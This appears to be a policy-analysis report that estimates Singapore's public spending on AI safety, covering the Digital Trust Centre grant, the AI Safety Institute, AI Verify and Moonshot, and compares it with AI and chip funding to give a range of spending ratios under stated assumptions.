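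If the total included every input to AI, it would also be hard to decide where to stop. In his 2025 speech, Wong named AI as one of the energy-intensive industries of the future and added S$5 billion to a fund for clean power. If chip research counts because AI needs chips, some of that money should count too, because AI needs electricity.

The main count should leave out support for chips. This report defines AI spending as public money intended to build, attract or spread AI, and most chip support is meant more broadly to keep a large export industry in Singapore. Ideally the count would include only the share of chip support that serves AI, but the government doesn't publish that share, and the same packaging line can handle chips for data centres or cars. A second count includes all the chip research money to show how much this choice affects the total.

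### The count with and without chips

In Budget 2025, Wong set aside up to S$150 million for the Enterprise Compute Initiative, which pairs companies with cloud providers for AI tools, computing power and advice. He did not say whether the money came from the 2024 pledge, so the low count includes it in that pledge and the high count adds it as new money spread over five years.

The chip sums are also spread over five years, although the government gave no period for the R&D Fab or the power electronics centre.

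| Annual spending, S$ million | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI pledges and later grants | 400 | 494 |
| Enterprise Compute Initiative | 0 | 30 |
| **Total without chips** | **400** | **524** |
| Semiconductor flagship | 160 | 160 |
| Power electronics centre | 12 | 12 |
| R&D Fab | 0 | 100 |
| **Total with chips** | **572** | **796** |

Including chip research raises the low total by 43 per cent and the high total by 52 per cent. The totals with chips apply only from April 2026, when the flagship's funding began, to about the end of 2028. They exclude tax credits, cheap loans and land, so they are a minimum for public support to the industry. The hypothetical plant's S$100 million credit would add S$25 million a year if the government paid it over four years.

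## Counting the Digital Trust Centre and the AI Safety Institute

Excluding chips, Singapore's AI pledges total S$400 million to S$524 million a year. The safety count starts with the S$50 million grant to the Digital Trust Centre. The government created the grant for a broader purpose than AI safety, and about a third of its term had passed when the centre became the national AI safety institute.

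### One grant, announced twice

On 14 July 2021 Teo told a conference on AI that Singapore would invest S$50 million over five years in "digital trust", meaning people's confidence in digital services and the organisations behind them. IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021) lists IMDA and NRF as the funders. At the following year's event, on 1 June 2022, Teo announced that NTU would host a new national Digital Trust Centre, with S$50 million from IMDA and NRF. The two announcements appear to describe the same S$50 million, so adding them to get S$100 million would probably count the money twice.

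The two announcements almost certainly concern the same money. The amount and the funders match, and EDB referred to the 2021 pledge when it described the new centre. The best evidence is that the centre mentions only one grant of S$50 million when it describes its own funding.

The Digital Trust Centre has two reported launch dates. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) announced the launch on 1 June, but Lam Kwok Yan, the centre's executive director, dates it to 1 November. The grant began on 1 October 2022. Lam wrote on the centre's website that the agencies had invested the money "over the next five years", which would put the end of the grant at 30 September 2027. This date is inferred, since neither IMDA nor the centre has published one. Counting five years from the 2021 announcement would give July 2026, but the later date is much more plausible because the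 government had not yet chosen a host for the centre in 2021.

Some reports also gave the sum in the wrong currency, such as Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. This is probably because Singapore's agencies often write "$50 million" without saying which dollar they mean. The grant is worth about US$39 million at the January 2026 exchange rate, so the mistake overstates it by 28 per cent. Some think tanks use US$37 million, which is correct at an earlier exchange rate.

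The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million is easy to confuse with a separate S$50 million for the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, which works on hate speech, misinformation and deepfakes. *New centre to help S’pore fight online harms gets 50m funding* (Abdullah, 2024) reported that funding in May 2024, five days before the Digital Trust Centre became the AI Safety Institute.

### What the grant was for

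The 2021 announcement listed three areas of work: privacy-protecting technologies, digital identity, and the testing of digital products. By June 2022 there were four, called Trusted Analysis, Trusted Identity, Trusted Compute and Trusted Accreditation. Only Trusted Accreditation was mainly about checking AI systems.

Trusted Analysis covers ways to learn from sensitive data without revealing it. One method is federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. Hospitals could use it to build a model for choosing cancer treatments without sharing patients' records. Trusted Identity covers ways to prove who someone is, or who owns a digital asset, using cryptography, biometrics or blockchains. Trusted Compute covers calculations run on someone else's machines, where the user needs proof that the result is correct and that nobody interfered.

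Trusted Accreditation concerns methods for testing and auditing products, including AI. In the Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call*, which opened in June 2023, this area covered fairness, robustness, the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs, and hallucination, generative AI's tendency to produce false statements. Researchers could therefore apply for funding for AI testing almost a year before the safety institute existed.

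The grant had to pay for more than research. The centre promised companies a "sandbox", a protected computing environment where they could try out ways of sharing data, and engineers to help them build products. It planned to train 100 researchers and engineers. It also became Singapore's partner in a privacy technology project with an AI centre in Montreal. These aims had more to do with Singapore's position as a business hub than with the dangers of advanced AI, which few governments were discussing in 2022.

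### The designation of May 2024

IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024. The centre's notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), is two lines long and doesn't mention money. IMDA writes in *About Trust Technologies* that the centre "will also be addressing gaps in global AI safety science" in addition to its existing work. The only funding IMDA describes there is the original support under RIE2025.

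The new research areas were methods for testing AI models, safe design and deployment, ways to limit harm from AI-generated content, and input to government policy. The centre's earlier work overlapped with the testing area, so research could begin without a new budget. But the centre had to find people and time for the institute from a grant whose objectives did not shrink.

The institute might have received new money without publicity. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from a European think tank then known as ICFG, called the S$50 million a setup grant and said the remaining amount was unknown. A few weeks later, IAPS listed the institute's current funding as "unclear", but it took its funding figures for Singapore from the ICFG briefing, so the two findings are not independent. Still, IAPS also cited IMDA's official factsheet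 on the designation, and would probably have used a new sum if the factsheet had contained one.

A designation without a budget would be normal for Singapore. *Hungary and AI* (2025), which compares Hungary's AI policies with Singapore's, notes that many actions under Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0 have no disclosed funding, either because several ministries share them or because they are part of broader digital programmes.

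By 22 May 2024 the grant had run for just under 20 of its 60 months. If the centre had spent evenly, it would have used about S$16 million and had S$34 million left. But much of that balance was not available to the new institute. The centre had planned to award its first research projects in November 2023, and those awards could last up to three years.

It is therefore misleading to call the S$50 million a "setup grant" for Singapore's safety institute. The institute inherited a research programme that was already running and whatever part of the budget was still uncommitted, rather than receiving S$50 million to get started.

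### Where S$10 million a year comes from

The only firm basis for the figure of S$10 million a year is dividing S$50 million by five years. IMDA and the centre give the total and, in places, the five-year period, but neither states an annual budget for the centre or the institute.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, found that the annual budgets of institutes in the network "hover around $10 million". This does not confirm the similar figure for Singapore, because it is in US dollars (about S$13 million) and describes a typical budget across a group of countries.

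An average of S$10 million a year also poorly describes spending in any particular year, because the centre gave out part of the money through two competitions with fixed dates. Its research call offered up to S$2 million per project for up to three years, starting from December 2023. Its innovation call, for universities and research institutes working with companies, offered up to S$1 million per project for 12 months, starting from mid-February 2025. Both limits include a 30 per cent allowance for the host institution's overheads.

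The centre has published the titles of the 17 winning projects but not the amount each received. The Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* lists nine research projects and eight innovation projects. If every project received the maximum, the research awards would total S$18 million and the innovation awards S$8 million, or S$26 million together. That would leave at least S$24 million for other spending, which presumably includes the centre's staff and engineers, the sandbox, scholarships and, since 2024, the safety institute's testing.

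If the centre spends that S$24 million evenly over five years, at S$4.8 million a year, and the projects also spend their awards evenly, total spending would be S$4.8 million in the grant's first year, before any projects started. In 2025 it would be almost S$18 million, with S$4.8 million for general spending, S$6 million for research and S$7 million for innovation. In the first nine months of 2027, after the last projects end, it would be only S$3.6 million. The true figures will differ, but the S$10 million average is probably too high for the start and end of the grant and too low for the middle. It is still the right figure to compare with the AI pledges, because their totals also assume even spending.

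### How much of the grant is for AI safety

Many of the 17 projects have little to do with testing AI systems, studying their risks or making them more reliable. The innovation projects include a system to share shipping data for predicting fuel consumption, a privacy tool for monitoring incidents in preschools, and a data service for financial products that run on several blockchains. Some of these use AI, but none is mainly about whether AI is safe.

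The Singapore AI Safety Institute has published its own list of relevant work, which contains six of the nine research projects. Five clearly concern AI safety:

- testing and repairing unfair AI systems
- checking how far to trust reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- making generative AI more robust and less prone to hallucination
- finding and reducing the risks of diffusion models, which generate images
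- evaluating methods that explain AI decisions

The sixth is about verifiable computation, which lets a user check that an untrusted computer did a calculation correctly. The institute links it to improving large language models, but it is mostly cryptography and would have belonged in the centre even without an AI safety institute.

Two of the eight innovation projects qualify based on their titles. One uses causal analysis to safeguard large models, and the other proposes a blockchain framework for AI safety and verification.

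The Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call* opened less than four weeks after the designation and included a strand called "Safe AI", for harmful content, disinformation and the alignment of AI with human values. Only a quarter of the winners worked on AI safety, compared with more than half in the 2023 research call. The two competitions had different aims, since innovation projects had to solve a business problem with a company partner, and the centre had probably planned the innovation call before May 2024. Even so, the designation did not visibly move the centre's grant money towards AI safety.

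The estimate below assumes that each project received the maximum award. There is no breakdown of the remaining S$24 million, so the estimate applies an assumed share to it.

| S$ million over five years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on AI safety | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| Other spending on AI safety | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| **Total** | **12** | **24** | **32** |
| Share of the S$50 million | 24% | 48% | 64% |
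| Average per year | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The low estimate counts only the two generative AI projects from the research call and the two projects from the innovation call. It also assumes that a quarter of the other spending went to AI safety, because accreditation was one of the centre's four areas. The middle estimate adds the projects on fairness, reinforcement learning and explanation, and counts half of the other spending. The high estimate adds verifiable computation. It counts all of the other spending after the designation and a quarter of the other spending before it, or three-quarters overall.

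The assumption about maximum awards has a fairly small effect on the estimate. If the average award was half the maximum, the share would range from about 25 to 70 per cent, with the middle still close to half. The share of the other spending matters much more, and a published staff list or set of accounts for the institute would remove most of the uncertainty about it.

Different definitions of safety can put the share outside this range. The institute's own framework includes privacy technology and digital identity among its goals, which links nearly all of the centre's work to AI safety. Under that framework, the whole S$10 million a year counts. CSIS uses "AI safety" only for risks from AI at or beyond the current state of the art. Few of the 17 projects would clearly meet that definition, so the share might fall below 24 per cent. The institute's research programme also includes some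 ordinary AI development, since one of its six listed topics is teaching language models specialist knowledge.

The middle estimate, about S$5 million a year, is the most reasonable single figure for this grant. The S$10 million estimate counts blockchain finance and preschool monitoring as AI safety, while the S$2.4 million estimate leaves out work on bias and explainability that most governments now include in AI safety.

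### What the grant leaves out

The centre is only half of the institute. IMDA staff handle the institute's policy work and foreign relations and, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, help with the technical work. Since IMDA is one of the two bodies giving the grant, it is very unlikely to be using the grant to pay its own staff.

IMDA officials do substantial work on AI safety. The agreement with Britain pairs IMDA with the British technology department and the Digital Trust Centre with the British safety institute, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. Microsoft's AI safety agreement, which CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported in June, is with IMDA rather than the centre. IMDA officials also wrote *Strengthening global AI safety*, which promotes the Singapore Consensus, a set of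 research priorities that more than 100 experts agreed on in 2025.

IMDA hasn't published how many people do this or what they cost. If, for example, ten officials each cost S$200,000 a year, including overheads, they would add S$2 million to the middle estimate for the grant, raising it by about 40 per cent, from S$4.8 million to S$6.8 million a year. Twenty officials would nearly double the estimate. Leaving IMDA out therefore understates Singapore's safety spending, possibly by as much as the uncertainty over the grant.

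If IMDA publishes a total for its AI safety work, that total may include its contribution to the centre. Adding the total to the S$50 million would then count some money twice. IMDA and NRF have not said how they split the grant.

Companies also contribute. Innovation projects require a company to supply staff, and NTU runs joint laboratories on digital trust with Mastercard and the payments company Ant International. A comparison of public spending should leave out this private support, just as the AI total leaves out OpenAI's S$300 million.

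### After September 2027

The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million grant began in October 2022 and will probably end in September 2027. In November 2026, the centre still described its work as funded by that grant. Neither the centre nor IMDA appears to have announced a renewal or top-up by December 2026. A renewal could still come late, or the agencies could let the centre spend any leftover money after the grant ends.

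The original money came from RIE2025, which ended in March 2026, so the natural source of a new grant would be RIE2030. The government could also fund the same researchers through the responsible AI work in the January 2026 research plan. That money would already be part of the S$1 billion for AI research, so anyone counting safety spending would have to move it from the AI total to the safety total instead of adding it as new money.

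Until there is an announcement, the annual figures for this grant apply only up to September 2027. The 2024 pledge for compute, talent and industry runs more than a year longer, and the AI research plan continues until 2030.

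## Counting AI Verify and other public safety work

The Digital Trust Centre's grant provides about S$5 million a year for AI safety on the middle estimate, and IMDA's own staff are an additional cost. IMDA also owns the AI Verify Foundation, which develops the government's AI testing tools. Other public bodies work on responsible AI, online harms and the security of AI systems. The cost of much of this work is unclear, so several of the sums counted here are estimates.

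### What AI Verify checks

AI Verify consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit. IMDA developed both with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, and released them for an international pilot in May 2022. The framework has 11 principles, including transparency, fairness, robustness, security, data governance, accountability and human oversight. Companies use it to assess their own AI systems and can show the resulting reports to customers or regulators.

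The toolkit measures three of the principles directly: fairness, explainability (whether people can tell what drove a result) and robustness (whether the system copes with unusual or faulty inputs). The other principles depend mostly on how the company manages the system, so the framework uses process checks, which are questions the company answers with documents as evidence. For accountability, the company might have to show who approves changes to a model and who handles complaints.

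The principles match several foreign frameworks, including the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO 42001. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* presents this as letting companies test against shared benchmarks instead of each country's own rules.

IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* warns that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. The company has to judge the results.

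### Testing a loan model

Suppose a bank has built a model that decides whether to approve personal loans. The bank tests the model on 2,000 loans that it granted before the model existed, so it knows which customers repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who repaid | 800 | 800 |
| Repaid, and the model would approve | 720 | 600 |
| Defaulted, and the model would approve | 60 | 30 |

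The fairness test compares men and women among customers who repaid. The model would have approved 90 per cent of the men but only 75 per cent of the women, a gap of 15 percentage points between equally reliable borrowers.

Another common measure covers only the customers the model would approve. Of these, 92 per cent of the men and 95 per cent of the women repaid. This difference points the same way as the first result, because women have to be safer borrowers than men to get a loan. The bank could still cite these figures to argue that the model does not favour men who are bad risks. It must decide which measure matters and how large a gap it will accept.

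The explainability test estimates how much each input affects the decision. Here it might show that the model relies heavily on years of unbroken employment, which would count against women who had taken time off to raise children. The bank could then remove that input, retrain the model and repeat the fairness test.

To test robustness, the toolkit adds small errors to the data, such as slightly wrong incomes. The model made the right decision on 1,630 of the 2,000 loans, or 81.5 per cent. If the errors reduce this to 79 per cent, the bank can probably accept that. A fall to 60 per cent would mean that ordinary typing mistakes could change who gets a loan.

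The bank would also have to complete the process checks, documenting, for example, whether it tells applicants that it uses AI and whether an employee can overrule the model.

The bank pays the staff who do all this, while public money funds the software and guidance. The number of companies that use AI Verify is therefore a poor measure of its cost to the government.

### How Moonshot differs

The toolkit cannot test generative AI. A loan model gives one of two answers, which the tester can compare with what the customer did, but a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, and some of its worst failures appear only when a user tries to cause them.

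IMDA introduced a tool for this, Project Moonshot, in 2024. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. If the same bank had a customer service chatbot, testers could ask it 500 questions about the bank's loans and count the false answers, then try to trick it into revealing another customer's balance.

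Moonshot supplies tools for the tests in IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for generative AI applications. The kit focuses on four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. IMDA has also extended the AI Verify framework to cover generative AI, so the bank can use AI Verify's process checks for its chatbot, but it needs Moonshot or a similar tool for the technical tests.

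### Who owns the AI Verify Foundation

IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. Its *About the Foundation* describes it as a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. The foundation's membership charter indicates that it is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders but has legal members who promise to pay a fixed sum if it closes. IMDA is presumably the only legal member.

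The companies that join are members by contract only. The AI Verify Foundation's charter states that they have none of the rights that company law gives to legal members. There are two classes:

- Premier members each appoint one representative to a governing committee, which guides the Foundation's strategy and the development of its tools.
- General members take part in the community but have no vote on the committee.

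*Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann, lists seven premier members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company. The foundation now lists nine, without Aicadium but with Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro. Decisions need two-thirds of the representatives to be present and a majority of votes, so four of the nine could carry a vote at a meeting of six.

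This gives companies a lot of influence over the tools. Resaro sells AI testing and helps guide the development of software that it may use in its own business. But the charter does not list the budget among the committee's responsibilities, and IMDA, as the owner, probably controls it.

### Looking for the Foundation's budget

The membership charter sets no fee. Any fee would be in the agreement that each company signs with the Foundation, which covers members' benefits and duties. The AI governance chapter of IMDA's 2024/25 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, reports that the Foundation's membership tripled to 200 companies in a year, but gives no budget, grant or staff number. IMDA's accounts should include a subsidiary's spending, but they would normally combine it with the agency's own.

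Entering zero would still be wrong, because the charter mentions Foundation staff, and someone has to maintain the software, recruit members and organise testing. A zero would imply that this work is free, when the figure is only missing. It would also leave the money out of both sides of the comparison, because the published parts of the AI pledges do not mention the Foundation either.

### Arranging tests by outside firms

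The Foundation's costs depend partly on a scheme that matches companies with specialist testers. In 2023 IMDA began a sandbox for evaluating generative AI, which testers such as Resaro, Deloitte, EY and TÜV SÜD joined. In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which had paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 testers by May. Changi General Hospital, for example, worked with the consultancy SoftServe to test a tool that summarises colonoscopy and laboratory reports for doctors.

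According to EDB, the pilot showed that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This need for skilled labour makes outside testing expensive, and one participant complained about the "cost and complexity" of organising it.

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. A company can enter an AI application that is in use or about to be. The Foundation introduces the company to possible testers, and the company chooses one after commercial discussions. The company and the tester have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the Foundation publishes. The test results remain confidential unless the participants agree to share them, and no regulator approves the product.

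IMDA and the Foundation do not charge for advice or introductions, but the testers may charge for their work. In AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide for applicants, the two bodies said they were "working towards partial funding" of these fees. The money would go to the company whose application is being tested, on conditions that include testing in Singapore. The guide gave no amount.

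IMDA and the Foundation also have commercial aims for the sandbox: they want it to remove obstacles to the use of generative AI and help a market for AI testing grow. A subsidy would still count as safety spending under the definition used here, because it would pay for tests of AI systems. It would not count under a definition limited to the dangers of the most advanced models, because the sandbox tests only applications, not the underlying models.

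### Estimating the Foundation's cost

The estimate below uses the same cost per person as the earlier example for IMDA officials, S$200,000 a year including overheads. The staff numbers, the fees and the amounts for software and events are assumptions.

| Annual cost, S$ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (5, 15 or 30 people) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Software, computing and events | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
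| Subsidies for outside tests | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **4.5** | **10.0** |

Fewer than five people could hardly maintain two sets of tools, deal with 200 members and run the sandbox. Thirty is probably too many, because outside programmers can contribute code and the testing firms do the testing. The high total would also match the average annual value of the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant, and the government would probably have publicised another programme of that size.

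For the subsidies, the middle estimate assumes 20 tests a year with an average fee of S$50,000, of which the government pays half. The high estimate assumes 40 tests at S$100,000 each. The pilot arranged 17 pairings in about three months, so both test counts are plausible. The low estimate assumes the subsidies have not started.

Membership fees would reduce the public share of the cost. If each of the eight companies among the premier members paid S$50,000 a year, the middle estimate would fall from S$4.5 million to S$4.1 million. This is small compared with the uncertainty about staff.

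The cost of IMDA's own officials is separate from the Foundation's costs, but the two overlap if IMDA lends staff to the Foundation.

### Responsible AI in the research plan

The largest unknown is how much of the AI research plan's S$200 million a year will go to the research centres for responsible AI.

As a rough illustration, if the government divided the plan equally between fundamental research, applied research and talent, fundamental research would receive about S$67 million a year. If it then divided that money equally between the four fundamental research priorities, responsible AI would receive about S$16.7 million a year, more than three times the middle estimate for the Digital Trust Centre.

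The true figure is probably lower. In her speech announcing the plan, Teo spent several paragraphs on AI that uses less energy and water, and mentioned responsible AI only briefly. Research on efficient chips and new kinds of models may also need more expensive equipment. Still, even half of an even share would exceed S$8 million a year.

Most research on responsible AI would count as safety spending, since it usually covers bias, reliability and the risks of AI systems. However, until the government publishes a sum for safety, this report counts the money as AI spending, as it does the unexplained part of the 2024 pledge. The money stays in the comparison because the full S$200 million is already in the AI total, whereas a zero for the Foundation would leave its money out. This rule understates safety spending, so the broad total below includes the even split to show by how much.

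### Online safety

The Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety is the only other programme with a known funding figure, S$50 million. Over an assumed five years, that is S$10 million a year, as much as the Digital Trust Centre's entire grant.

The middle total leaves the centre out because a tool that detects a deepfake does not make the AI system that produced it any safer, and people also spread hate speech and misinformation without AI. The argument for including the centre is that AI makes convincing deepfakes and false news easy to produce, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists the risks of AI-generated content among its research areas. If a third of the centre's work were on deepfakes and counted as AI safety, that work would add S$3.3 million a year.

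### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Security Agency's work needs to be divided similarly. Protecting an AI system from hackers counts as safety work because it makes the system more reliable and easier to control, but using AI to protect other computers does not count.

Most measures in the agency's 2026 plans concern ordinary cybersecurity. Rajah & Tann's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) lists stricter certification for companies that run critical systems, sharing of classified threat information and tougher standards for home routers. The agency will also test AI as a defensive tool. The summary mentions stronger safeguards for high-risk AI, such as the most advanced models, but gives no spending figure for any of these measures.

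The middle total includes S$1 million a year for an assumed five specialists at the agency working on the security of AI systems, and the broad total includes the cost of an assumed ten. These are placeholders for work that costs something, and a published figure should replace them.

### AI Singapore

AI Singapore, which has helped hundreds of organisations use AI, is mainly a programme for developing and spreading the technology. Any grants it makes for research on, say, bias or alignment would count under the middle definition, while those for research on AI law or ethics would count only under the broad one.

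The totals include no separate amount for such grants. AI Singapore's research money may come from the same national budgets as the AI research plan, so a separate entry could count it twice. Leaving the grants out may make the totals slightly too low.

### Three definitions and three totals

The three totals use different definitions of AI safety.

- **Narrow:** testing generative AI and studying its risks, which is the closest to the work of the British and American institutes.
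- **Middle:** testing any AI system, studying its risks, or making it more reliable and controllable.
- **Broad:** everything the government does for trust in digital technology that has a close link to AI, including privacy tools, digital identity and online safety.

| Annual safety spending, S$ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Centre | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| AI Verify Foundation | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
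| IMDA officials | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Security of AI systems | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Online safety centre | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Responsible AI research | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| **Total** | **4.9** | **12.3** | **47.2** |

The narrow total assumes that a third of the Foundation's middle estimate goes to Moonshot and other work on generative AI. It treats the security of AI systems as cybersecurity. The three totals assume that 5, 10 and 20 IMDA officials work on AI safety, and the broad figure includes those who write general governance frameworks.

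The middle total of S$12.3 million a year best matches the definition of AI spending, since both count money by its purpose, but it is imprecise. It would be S$9.3 million with the low estimate for the Foundation and S$17.8 million with the high one. Adding an even split for responsible AI would raise it to S$29 million, so the government could change the result more by publishing its responsible AI spending than by publishing the Foundation's accounts.

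The broad total includes S$16.7 million for responsible AI that is also in the AI total, so anyone using the broad total has to subtract that amount from the AI total. All three totals include the Digital Trust Centre's grant, which will probably end in September 2027.

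## Calculating the ratio of safety to AI spending

The middle count of safety spending, S$12.3 million a year, depends on guesses about staff at IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the Cyber Security Agency. The government has published the amounts of the Digital Trust Centre's grant and the three largest AI and chip sums, so the calculation starts with those four published figures and uses the estimates later.

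### Matching the periods

| Sum | Period | S$ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Centre, S$50 million | October 2022 to September 2027 | 10 |
| Compute, talent and industry, S$1 billion | Early 2024 to early 2029 | 200 |
| AI research plan, S$1 billion | 2025 to 2030 | 200 |
| Semiconductor flagship, S$800 million | April 2026 to March 2031 | 160 |

All four sums cover five years, so dividing them by five does not change the ratios. S$50 million is 2.5 per cent of S$2 billion, and S$10 million is 2.5 per cent of S$400 million. Annual figures are needed for sums that cover other periods, such as the S$45 million for manufacturers over three years, and they make clear which years a ratio describes.

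MDDI says the research plan runs "over five years, from 2025 to 2030". Five financial years, from April 2025 to March 2030, fit this wording better than six calendar years, and give an annual average of S$200 million rather than S$167 million. The Singapore government places the whole sum under RIE2030, which began in April 2026, but Lee reported that it also draws on RIE2025. If the money starts only in April 2026, the annual average is the same but applies a year later.

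Assuming an April 2025 start, the safety grant and the two AI pledges overlap for 30 months, until September 2027. The semiconductor flagship overlaps with them for only the last 18 of those months. A ratio that includes all four sums therefore applies only to those 18 months.

The ratio looks higher in earlier years. In 2023 the centre's S$10 million grant was 10 per cent of the first tranche of AI research money, which was about S$100 million a year. The grant was 5 per cent of the 2024 pledge alone, and the research plan brings the figure down to 2.5 per cent. These figures exaggerate the decline because the early AI totals are incomplete. The government's wider estimate of AI spending under RIE2025 is about S$390 million a year from April 2021. On that basis the grant was 2.6 per cent of AI spending in 2023 and 1.7 per cent after the 2024 pledge began. The S$390 million may include some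 of the grant, which also came from RIE2025 according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*, but removing it would barely change the result.

Uneven spending could change the ratio from year to year. If the government bought all S$500 million of compute within two years, AI spending would be S$550 million in each of those years and S$300 million in each of the others. The safety grant would then be 1.8 per cent of AI spending in the two buying years and 3.3 per cent in the other years.

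### The cases with published sums

The simplest case sets the grant against the 2024 pledge:

S$10 million ÷ S$200 million = 5 per cent

Adding the research plan doubles the AI side and halves the ratio:

S$10 million ÷ S$400 million = 2.5 per cent

Adding the semiconductor flagship takes the other side to S$560 million:

S$10 million ÷ S$560 million = 1.8 per cent

The last figure falls to 1.5 per cent if the R&D Fab's funding is separate from the flagship. Mothership (2025) reported the S$500 million investment in March 2025, nine months before the government announced the flagship, which is weak evidence that the two are separate.

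The second case is the best of the three, because the first leaves out half of the AI money and the third includes spending on chips for cars and phones. But all three treat the whole grant as AI safety money, including its projects on blockchain finance and ship fuel. If only half of the grant is for AI safety, the ratios fall to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.9 per cent.

### Checking the "half" against the centre's staff

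Seven of the centre's 17 listed projects clearly concern AI safety, which gives some support for a share near half. Its staff list suggests a lower share. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* lists 30 staff apart from its directors and professors. For six of them, it lists duties such as grant administration or partnerships instead of research interests. Of the other 24, six have AI safety or red-teaming among their interests, and two more have AI security or explainable AI, which the middle definition of safety also covers. Most of the rest work on blockchains, privacy or digital identity.

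A third of the centre's researchers have a stated interest in AI safety. The middle estimate for the grant assumed that half of the S$24 million not spent on projects went to safety. Using a third instead gives S$8 million. Adding the S$12 million for safety projects brings the total to S$20 million, which is 40 per cent of the grant, or S$4 million a year rather than S$4.8 million. The three ratios become 2, 1 and 0.7 per cent.

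The staff list is only a rough check. A listed research interest is weak evidence of how someone spends their working time, and the list may omit recent hires, since part of the same web page still uses the digital ministry's pre-2024 name. The S$0.8 million difference is also small compared with the other uncertainties, so the totals below keep the original estimate.

### Moving research money across

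The responsible AI work in the research plan could change the result much more, because moving money from one side to the other changes both. Suppose a tenth of the plan, S$20 million a year, pays for responsible AI. Safety spending rises from S$10 million to S$30 million, and AI spending falls from S$400 million to S$380 million:

S$30 million ÷ S$380 million = 7.9 per cent

If the S$20 million were also left in the AI total, the ratio would be 7.5 per cent. This error is small here but would grow as safety's share of spending rises.

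The even split used in the broad safety total gives S$16.7 million a year, which is 8.3 per cent of the plan. That share is close to the assumed tenth but is no better supported by evidence.

An earlier grant offers a rough check. AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* describes two competitions run by the national programme, one on robust AI and one on using AI to discover materials. If half of the S$20 million was for robust AI, and if it came from the first research tranche of more than S$500 million, the robust AI competition took about 2 per cent of the tranche. The same share of the new plan would be S$4 million a year.

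Two per cent is probably too low for the new plan, because other grants may have paid for similar work and responsible AI is now one of four named priorities for the new research centres. But the gap between S$4 million and S$20 million is a reason not to treat 10 per cent as a cautious assumption.

### All the results together

The baseline in the table is the middle count of safety spending divided by the low count of AI spending without chips, or S$12.3 million ÷ S$400 million. Each row below it changes only one item from the baseline.

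| Case | Safety, S$ million | AI, S$ million | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published sums only** | | | |
| Grant against 2024 pledge | 10 | 200 | 5.0% |
| Research plan added | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Chip flagship added | 10 | 560 | 1.8% |
| Research plan added, 40% of grant counted | 4 | 400 | 1.0% |
| Research plan added, a tenth of it moved to safety | 30 | 380 | 7.9% |
| **Baseline, all safety work** | **12.3** | **400** | **3.1%** |
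| Responsible AI at 2% of research plan | 16.3 | 396 | 4.1% |
| Responsible AI at an even share | 29.0 | 383 | 7.6% |
| AI Verify Foundation, low to high cost | 9.3–17.8 | 400 | 2.3–4.5% |
| Centre's grant, low to high safety share | 9.9–13.9 | 400 | 2.5–3.5% |
| IMDA officials, 5 to 20 | 11.3–14.3 | 400 | 2.8–3.6% |
| High AI total | 12.3 | 524 | 2.3% |
| Chip research included, low to high | 12.3 | 572–796 | 2.2–1.5% |
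| No renewal of the centre's grant | 7.5 | 400 | 1.9% |
| **Other definitions of safety** | | | |
| Narrow | 4.9 | 400 | 1.2% |
| Broad | 47.2 | 383 | 12.3% |

Of the unknowns, the share of the research plan that goes to responsible AI affects the ratio most. An even share would more than double the baseline ratio, while varying the AI Verify Foundation's cost across its full range would change the ratio by only about two percentage points.

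The choice of definition matters even more, because the broad ratio is ten times the narrow one, and no published budget can settle which to use. The narrow figure, about 1 per cent, is the better guide to how much Singapore spends on testing generative AI. The broad figure, 12 per cent, covers something closer to trust in digital technology.

### Sums missing from both sides

The AI spending total is a minimum. If each of the two large pledges were 10 per cent above its stated minimum, the baseline ratio would fall from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent. Newer sums are also stated as minimums, as in CNA's *More than S$45 million set aside to help Singapore manufacturers adopt AI* (2026). The government has also promised additional research money "as needed" for the AI missions, without stating a limit.

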